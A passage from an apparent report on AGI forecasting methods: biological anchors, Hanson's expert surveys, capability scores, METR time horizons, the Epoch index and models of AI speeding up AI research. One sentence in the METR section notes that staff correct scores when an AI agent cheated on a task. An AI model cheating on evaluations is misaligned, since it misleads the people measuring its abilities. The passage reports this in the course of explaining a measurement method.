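| Evolution | 12.1 | 10.3 |

If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, each order of magnitude takes one year.

AI has passed the lifetime anchor without causing anything like an industrial revolution. Google trained its PaLM model in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, more than the anchor's unadjusted figure of 10^24. Cotra was right to give this anchor little weight, although slow adoption could mean that current systems are more capable than their economic effects suggest.

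The short-horizon anchor is one to three years away at the recent pace. The effective horizon is how long a model waits for feedback in training. Today's models learn mostly by predicting the next token, with almost immediate feedback, yet they often finish software tasks that take a person a day, which is evidence for a short horizon. Astral Codex Ten considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI, but this confuses the effective horizon with the length of a task. If training runs pass 10^32 in 2020 terms and the resulting systems still cannot do most cognitive work, the longer horizons become more likely.

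The genome anchor has lost most of its relevance because developers are not building the compact networks it describes. A human genome holds less than a billion bytes, whereas GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters. The evolution anchor remains a distant outer limit, still ten orders of magnitude away even at the sixfold rate.

For the medium and long horizons, the date depends on how long the recent pace can last. If Anthropic's compute bill kept growing fourfold each year, it would rise in four years from about $40 billion a year to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of American GDP. Spending growth will have to slow before then, and algorithms would have to improve even faster to keep up the pace. If effective compute only doubled each year, AI would reach the medium-horizon anchor between about 2039 and 2045, and the long-horizon anchor between about 2047 and 2053, close to Cotra's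 original median.

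## Estimating what share of the distance has been covered

A forecaster can also ignore the inputs to AI and judge its results: how far have researchers come towards human level, and how long did it take them? If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps the same pace, it needs another

T × (1 − f) / f

years. A field that covered 10% of the distance in 20 years has 180 years to go, and one that covered 5% has 380. The best-known forecasts that put human-level AI centuries away come from this calculation.

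### Asking researchers about their own fields

Robin Hanson, who also proposed the growth modes described earlier, did AI research from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he returned to a conference on probability in AI and tried to judge two decades of progress. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that this part of AI had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

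Over the next five years, Hanson asked about a dozen more experts the same question at talks and workshops. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10% for representing knowledge, Claire Cardie 20% for processing language, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Two experts said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which find solutions that obey a set of rules, had passed human level before the 20 years began.

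Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and "maybe a great many centuries". His book *The Age of Em* (2016) narrowed this to two to four centuries for half of AI's subfields to reach human level. Broadly capable AI would take longer, because it would probably need most subfields to reach that level. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later calculated a median wait of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% in 2012 gives exactly this figure, because covering 5% of the distance in 20 years implies 400 years in total, and 28 of those had passed by 2020.

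Hanson wanted people to judge each field as researchers had defined it 20 years earlier, since anyone looking back can pick out areas that did well. This is a sensible precaution, but it treats progress in each field as separate. Language models have since improved translation, summarizing and question answering together, using one general method. Cardie's answer, given in 2013, implied human-level language processing in 2093. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in 2025, on the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues chose for their definition of AGI. Those tests do not cover everything the field studies, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 68 years.

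Nine of Hanson's respondents commented on the pace of progress, and four of them said it was rising. Three of those four, answering in 2015 and 2016, said the acceleration had begun in the previous two to five years. Fitting a straight line to 20 years of progress gives such a recent change very little weight.

### A larger survey and a much shorter wait

In 2016 AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers. It asked how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. The 107 usable answers implied a median wait of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of Hanson's figure. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had noted that experts asked for a date expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years, far sooner than Hanson's percentages implied. In the larger survey the two kinds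 of estimate no longer conflicted, at least when researchers were asked directly for the year by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving.

Hanson pointed out that he had questioned only people with at least 20 years in their field. AI Impacts therefore split the 2016 answers by experience:

| Time in the field | Answers | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
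| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

Experience clearly matters, but eight veterans are too few to support a precise figure, and their estimate is still less than half of Hanson's. The choice of fields may explain some of the remaining gap, because the 2016 survey left out areas such as reasoning by analogy.

Veterans and newcomers can give very different estimates from the same facts. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance from 1996 to 2011 and another 19% from 2011 to 2016, leaving 76%. A researcher who joined in 1996 saw 24% covered in 20 years, which implies 63 more years at that pace. A colleague who joined in 2011 saw 19% covered in five years, which implies only 20 more. The newcomer's estimate is better if the faster pace lasts, and the veteran's is better if it was temporary. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said their field was accelerating.

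Another explanation is that young researchers tend to join fast-moving fields and may overrate what they have seen there. But the fast-moving field in 2016 was deep learning, which produced today's most capable systems, so the newcomers were well placed to judge.

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that the current boom did not look different from earlier ones. He argued that nobody had a good sense of how much research remained, which was a reason to doubt that human-level AI was only five years away. He also distrusted researchers' forecasts of dates 50 years ahead, because their answers changed with the wording of the question. The answers to his own question deserve similar distrust, because they changed tenfold with the choice of respondents.

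### What a constant pace requires

In the two decades before Hanson's survey, the amount of computing that AI researchers used grew roughly a thousandfold. If researchers need the same growth to keep up the same pace, the figure of 372 more years implies that computing power would multiply by about 10^56. Starting from GPT-3's training run of 10^23 FLOP, that gives a run of 10^79 FLOP, far more than the 10^41 FLOP Cotra estimated for the whole evolution of animal brains.

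Hanson could reply that AI research lacks ideas rather than computing, or that computing will stop getting cheaper long before then. But if it does stop, the past 20 years are no longer a fair sample of the years to come. It seems more likely that a field's visible results come late, after much of the necessary growth in computing has happened. If the share of the distance covered doubled every five years, a field would go from 5% to 100% in about 22 years, compared with 380 years if it progressed at a constant rate.

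### Scoring ten abilities

Hanson's respondents judged progress by eye. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced that judgment with a score, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together across many people. Each of the ten abilities is worth up to 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
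| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Full marks mean mastering everything tested, which is a higher standard than a college degree. They do not require physical skill, and a system with full marks might still be unable to do every job or run AI research alone.

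OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The total score rose by 30 points in those 29 months. At the same pace, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, and a model would score 100 in early 2029. That pace also implies a score of about 74 for the best model in December 2026. Comparing this figure with an actual score would be a useful test of the projection, but the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

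Any two points lie on a straight line, so the fit is no evidence of steady progress, and the individual scores give reasons to doubt it. Of the 43 missing points, 23 are for storing memories, retrieving them and speed, where GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4. The total cannot reach 100 unless these abilities start to improve. Ten of the 30 points gained came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked in these tests, and a developer can add a missing sense only once. Another six came from mathematics, where GPT-5 already has the maximum score, so further progress in mathematics cannot raise the total.

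The missing points may therefore be harder to gain than the earlier ones. Tests of memory storage include recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day or the ending of a novel draft read yesterday. Developers partly make up for the lack of memory storage by giving a model a very long text to work from, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this becomes too costly and unreliable for work that builds up over weeks. They also warn that such workarounds can mislead people about when AGI will arrive. Forecasts could be too late as well as too early, because a good enough workaround might let a system do most cognitive work while still scoring zero for memory storage.

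### A scale without equal units

Even with a third and a fourth score, a forecaster who divides a distance by a speed needs units that are the same size all the way along, as kilometres are. Scales that only rank things lack such units. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, puts diamond at 10, corundum at 9 and talc at 1 because each scratches the next, but laboratory measurements show a larger gap between diamond and corundum than between corundum and talc.

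AI capability has no known unit of the kilometre sort. Test scores can usually show that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but they cannot show whether the step from 27 to 57 was larger or smaller than the step from 57 to 100 will be. Changing how the points count leaves GPT-5 ahead or level, and moves the date:

| How the points count | When the straight line reaches 100% |
|---|---|
| As published | Early 2029 |
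| Square root of the total share | Early 2028 |
| Square of the total share | Early 2032 |
| Storing memories counts for half, the other nine abilities share the rest | Mid-2035 |
| Only the weakest ability counts | Never, since both models score zero |

The last row is extreme, but Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They say a system with 90 points and no memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. They weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

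The choice of scale matters most when little of the distance has been covered. The estimates in the first four rows differ by only about seven years for a model at 57%, but for a field at 5%, assuming doubling instead of steady steps changes the estimate by more than three centuries. This is a good reason to give Hanson's figure little weight.

It is also unclear whether the tests measure the same thing in machines as in people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that decades of research on human test-takers cannot settle this. Among people, someone with full marks in mathematics can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, so a high score on one test helps predict the rest. GPT-5's profile does not fit this pattern, so its score of 57 does not mean it is about halfway along a path that people follow.

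### Forecasting without equal units

One way to avoid the problem is to judge what each missing ability would take instead of counting points. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort advances into ordinary engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and shifts as large as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs one breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

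Their evidence for vision is fairly good. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models rose from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. They also found progress that doesn't show up in the ten scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got no points for avoiding false statements, but Anthropic's models of the time made far fewer of them, so there had already been progress on the problem. The evidence is weaker for intuitive physics, where the best models could barely tell possible videos from impossible ones. It is weakest for memory, where they argue mostly that AI companies are working on it and have ideas close to existing methods.

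Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When his essay with Hiscott was reposted, he added that newer models had made him more confident. His first date is close to that of the straight-line projection, which passes 95% in the second half of 2028, but he has better reasons for it. His forecast still depends on guessing when a breakthrough will come. A model could also score above 95% overall with only a little over half marks for storing memories.

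The other way is to collect many measurements over time. If some measure has changed regularly for years and a known value of it marks the goal, a forecaster can extend the trend to that value without knowing the true units of capability. Stretching the scale would change the shape of the curve but not the date at which it reaches that value. A forecaster needs more than two scores to tell which curve to extend, though twenty might be enough. Some researchers now use the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured in hours of human work.

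However, Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often reach their ceiling within two years. A long record therefore has to join several tests together, and the joins can look like changes in the pace of AI progress. Better tests may help, and in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues launched a public contest to create some. Even a regular trend gives a date for AGI only if the forecaster knows what value would count as AGI.

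## Trends in measured AI performance

The best-known measure for extrapolating AI performance is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of skilled human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the individual steps.

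### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians who re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

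An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's staff correct the score of any run in which the agent cheated, and fit a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time in minutes that a human takes to complete a task, and p is the AI's chance of completing it. A higher α means a more capable AI, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical AI with an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.7 would complete 94% of four-minute tasks, 80% of 16-minute tasks, 50% of 64-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take a little over four hours. Its 50% time horizon is therefore 64 minutes, and its 80% time horizon is 16 minutes.

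A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on the AI's own working time, which is usually several times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of a given length may consistently succeed at some tasks of that length and consistently fail at others. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

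Finally, METR plots each AI's horizon against its release date, on a scale where steady doubling makes a straight line. METR does not use the release dates to calculate the horizons, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the method does not force the growth to look exponential.

### A doubling time that has shortened

In the original data, the horizon of the best AI doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, but an exponential curve fitted much better.

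In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. The doubling time now depended heavily on where the trend line started:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Starting the trend later gives a faster pace with either set of tasks, which suggests that progress sped up. But the measured pace also depends on the tasks. Changing them cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly because the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks are probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the table's two columns measure slightly different things.

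METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

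METR published a new version on November 20, 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of its update. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates.

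### Extending the line

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a target is

time = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A working year is about 2,000 hours. From the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, that is 7.4 doublings, which take about 27 months at 3.6 months each and about 52 months at seven. Those waits end in the spring of 2028 and the middle of 2030. Starting instead from a 40-hour week in November 2026 leaves 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months and 40 months, and moves each date by only a few months. The next table uses the newer starting point for other targets:

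| Target | Doublings | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| A year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.0 | Early 2030 | Spring 2033 |

The pace matters more here than the exact starting point. The interval around Opus 4.6's horizon is very wide, but its upper end is only 3.6 doublings above its lower end, or 13 months at the recent pace. At that pace, setting the threshold at a career-long horizon instead of a year-long one moves the date by 19 months.

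None of these targets defines AGI, and it is not obvious that any finite horizon could. But if METR scored people as it scores AI, they would have finite horizons too, and an AI would only have to match them. METR's professionals failed many of the tasks they attempted, and METR leaves those failures out when it calculates a task's length. One might say that a human-level AI has no limit on the length of its tasks, because people can keep a project going for decades. That standard overstates what people can do, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate would never meet it.

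A more serious difficulty is that METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the horizon for some kind of cognitive work is a thousandth as long as the one for software and doubles equally fast, it will reach any given length ten doublings later, which is three years at 3.6 months each. If it doubles more slowly, the delay will be longer and will keep growing. So if AI reaches a year-long horizon on software tasks in 2028, AGI could arrive in 2028, in 2031 or much later, depending on how AI performs at work that METR's tasks mostly do not cover.

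METR's typical long task is more like fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Someone who spends a year repairing a complex system must remember what they learned in the first month, but GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

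### How far off the measurements could be

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for an AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with the time humans need. To compare the methods, they hid a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the AIs' results on them. Their curves predicted more accurately than the standard one on all 12 measures, although for most individual AIs the difference was too small to be sure of.

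They found that difficulty barely increases between two minutes and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This mostly affects GPT-4-era models, which had horizons between two and 30 minutes, and the methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

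The correction barely changes the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability directly and rescaled it, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. But their work does undermine confidence in extrapolating the trend, because nobody knows how much difficulty rises between tasks that take a human a week and tasks that take a year. If it hardly rises, the horizon could jump from a week to a year after a modest improvement in AI, and if it rises steeply, the horizon could stall while AI keeps getting better.

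Human timings are another source of error, since METR treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a LessWrong writer (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allows for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace.

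If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this bias.

Outside software, human time may not predict difficulty for AI at all. When METR tried to extend its method to understanding video, it found only a weak link. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and co-authors, which found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of tasks from the labor market. Where the link is weak, an AI may easily do a task that takes a person a day and fail one that takes ten minutes, and a horizon is of little use in predicting either result. Even in mathematics, which suits AI well, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that horizons were useful for ranking models but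 depended on the choice of people and problems.

### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, avoids human timings by combining the results of many tests. It uses a method that examiners developed for comparing students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, b. In the version that Epoch AI uses for a similar index of mathematics, the chance of a correct answer is

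1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results at once. A new, harder test can then join the scale as long as some models have taken both it and older tests, so the record can continue after models reach full marks on the older ones.

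ECI scores have no plain meaning on their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 and GPT-5's score of 150 only fix the scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Nobody can say what score would amount to AGI, so the ECI is of little use for directly estimating when AGI will arrive, but it can help show whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on each of four measures. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, which work through a problem at length before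 answering. Reasoning models brought a single jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, based on a set of programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. Only about a year of the results predate reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

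The three measures that sped up together all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In these fields a computer can check an answer, so developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Several curves that keep accelerating also predicted the results well, so the data fit either a single change of pace in 2024 or progress that will keep getting faster. Progress could also slow if the change came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies cannot sustain.

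There are signs of a second acceleration, at least at one company. METR estimates that Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did in the previous year and a half, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate covers internal models as well as public ones. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit an unchanged pace with one sudden step. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

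### Tasks that are tidier than real work

An AI with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day of someone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with full instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR times are new to the project, so a task that takes them two hours might take much less time for an employee who already knows the code, the customers and last week's discussion. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole of their work than when a program marked it.

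The choice of tasks also biases the measured trend. Developers can train models on tasks that a computer can mark, so a collection of such tasks is likely to contain the skills that are improving fastest.

In its November update, METR tried to correct for this with tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Poor results on two tasks don't yet show the rate of improvement, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. To measure it, METR will have to give the same tasks to several generations of models.

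In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how Epoch AI staff graded six recent models by hand on tasks the organisation does. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have roughly equal scores on the ECI, a combined index. This 17-point gap is a strong sign that the index does not capture something employers care about.

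Most of the models' faults were errors of judgment. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by checking themselves. But two Claude models performed as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. One small organisation's research is a narrow and demanding sample of the economy, but it is a closer test of AGI than programming is, because AGI has to do such work as well as the people who do it now.

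The sharpest criticism of the time horizon uses data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on the length of task their models complete for their own staff. METR had not measured these models, so the comparison uses horizons inferred from their ECI scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, 2026, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

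The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is constant. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, so for real work the dates in the table above would slip by about 18 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or about 35 months if each takes seven. But Naam reports that the gap widened from June to October, when OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the extrapolated dates would be useless for predicting when AI could do real work of a given length.

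However, the data cover only four months at one company, and staff may give harder jobs to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. The inferred horizons are also uncertain because they depend on the old relationship between the ECI and METR's results still holding far above the range where METR could measure reliably. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and its models might be ahead.

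Some requests may also be impossible for anyone, which can lower the 80% horizon substantially. If 15% of requests at every length were impossible, the invented AI with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed 80% of the time overall. It manages that only on tasks of up to four minutes, so its 80% horizon would fall from 16 minutes to four with no change in ability. A fourfold drop would explain part of a 33-fold gap but not most of it, and the rest is consistent with what METR and Epoch AI found when people did the grading.

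### Predicting unseen text

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, so it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks. In pretraining, before a developer trains the model to follow instructions or solve problems, the model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.69 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.39 corresponds to four. Researchers call this number of equally likely tokens the perplexity.

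A sudden change in how fast loss falls would be a useful signal. For example, a company might find that its models' loss on its own code was falling seven times as fast as before.

Scaling laws suggest the opposite. Under the Chinchilla law, the part of the loss a model can still remove falls by about 29% each time effective compute grows tenfold. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, that part would fall from 1 to 0.71, 0.50 and then 0.35, with each year's drop smaller than the last. For it to shrink seven times as fast in percentage terms, effective compute would have to grow about ten-million-fold a year, far more than bigger training runs can supply.

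Better algorithms could be one explanation, especially if they changed how fast loss falls as compute grows instead of just reducing the compute needed by a fixed share. A more ordinary explanation would be better data. A model trained on more code like the company's will predict the company's code better, but it won't necessarily predict legal contracts or medical records any better. Tracking loss on many kinds of text would help to distinguish the two explanations.

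Even a real acceleration in loss would not directly give a date for AGI. Loss averages over every token, most of which are easy to predict, and a small drop may come from the rare tokens that require a chain of reasoning or from slightly better guesses about variable names. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of training that seems to have caused much of the acceleration in the ECI and in time horizons.

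## Models of AI speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, extending a steady trend will give a date for general AI that is too late. Better AI does more of the work of building its successor, which then arrives sooner and does even more of the work on the next one. Several forecasters have modelled this loop, and in November 2026 METR published an estimate of how strong it is inside a leading AI company.

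### What makes the loop speed up or fade

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labor. That labor adds to total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments. More research effort then produces more capable AI.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on two quantities. Suppose AI's capability, measured in effective compute, has just doubled. Let E be the factor by which this raises research effort, and D the factor by which the next doubling needs more work than the last, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. The next doubling then takes b times as long as the last one, where

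b = D / E

If each doubling raises effort by 60% and the next one needs 30% more work, b, the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's, is 1.3/1.6, or about 0.81, so each doubling is about a fifth shorter than the last. If the next one needs 90% more work, b is 1.19 and progress slows down. With a b of 0.7 and a first doubling of 12 months, all later doublings would fit into the following 28 months, as in the hyperbolic curves for world output, though physical limits would end the acceleration before then.

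Limited compute for experiments can keep E low. In a simple economic model, research effort is the square root of the product of labor and compute, so ten times the labor with the same compute gives only 3.2 times the effort. In a stricter model, where the scarcest input limits progress, extra labor eventually adds almost nothing. But even a feedback loop that fades can bring AGI forward by speeding up progress for a while.

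In July 2026 METR (2026) discussed "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", a paper that two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists. The researchers were least certain about how much a gain in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress. Shortages of data, training compute or experiments could each end an acceleration early, but they did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

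### From Davidson's model to the AI Futures Model

Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 estimates the compute that AGI requires in the same way as Cotra's biological anchors, but also accounts for AI speeding up progress toward AGI. It divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from doing 20% of them to all of them. As AI takes over tasks, algorithms improve faster, which increases effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

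The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, uses METR's time horizon instead of the comparison with the brain. It extends the time horizon to a level that its authors think would allow AI to do all of a company's coding, which gives the effective compute required for the first milestone, the Automated Coder. At that point, a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then projects the company's compute, its human staff and how much AI helps them, to calculate when effective compute will reach the required level.

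Automated coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but someone still has to choose them. The model therefore also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from results. An AI that also matches the best human researcher in research taste is a Superhuman AI Researcher. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is closest to AGI because it requires AI to be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors say they translate research ability into general ability only very roughly.

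With the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the authors, preferred in December, research taste alone did not produce an accelerating loop, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the last (b = 1.2). In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings got shorter.

The new model also corrected the one behind AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario. The earlier model rested on the implicit assumption that algorithms would not get harder to improve. It also left out compute for experiments, and a programming bug made AI's help with research grow too quickly before coding was fully automated. With both models at median settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 in the earlier model to December 2031 in the new one. The group attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect from AI doing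 research, and about one year each to including compute for experiments, lower projections of compute and staff, and new estimates of other quantities.

Even the corrected model depends heavily on judgment. It assumes that each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the last, partly because AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. If the doublings stayed equally hard, the Automated Coder would arrive five years later, in 2034, under co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's settings. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warned that changing this assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Lifland made his personal median about a year and a half later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data.

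### Two revisions before November 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change rests on his judgment about what the trend means rather than on measured horizons.

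Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to rely less on such judgments. In August they added two other ways to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred coding uplift because they were less uncertain about how much of it an Automated Coder would provide.

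The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one, the gain from AI, doubles at a steady rate. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift and U is the uplift from an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The gain had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028.

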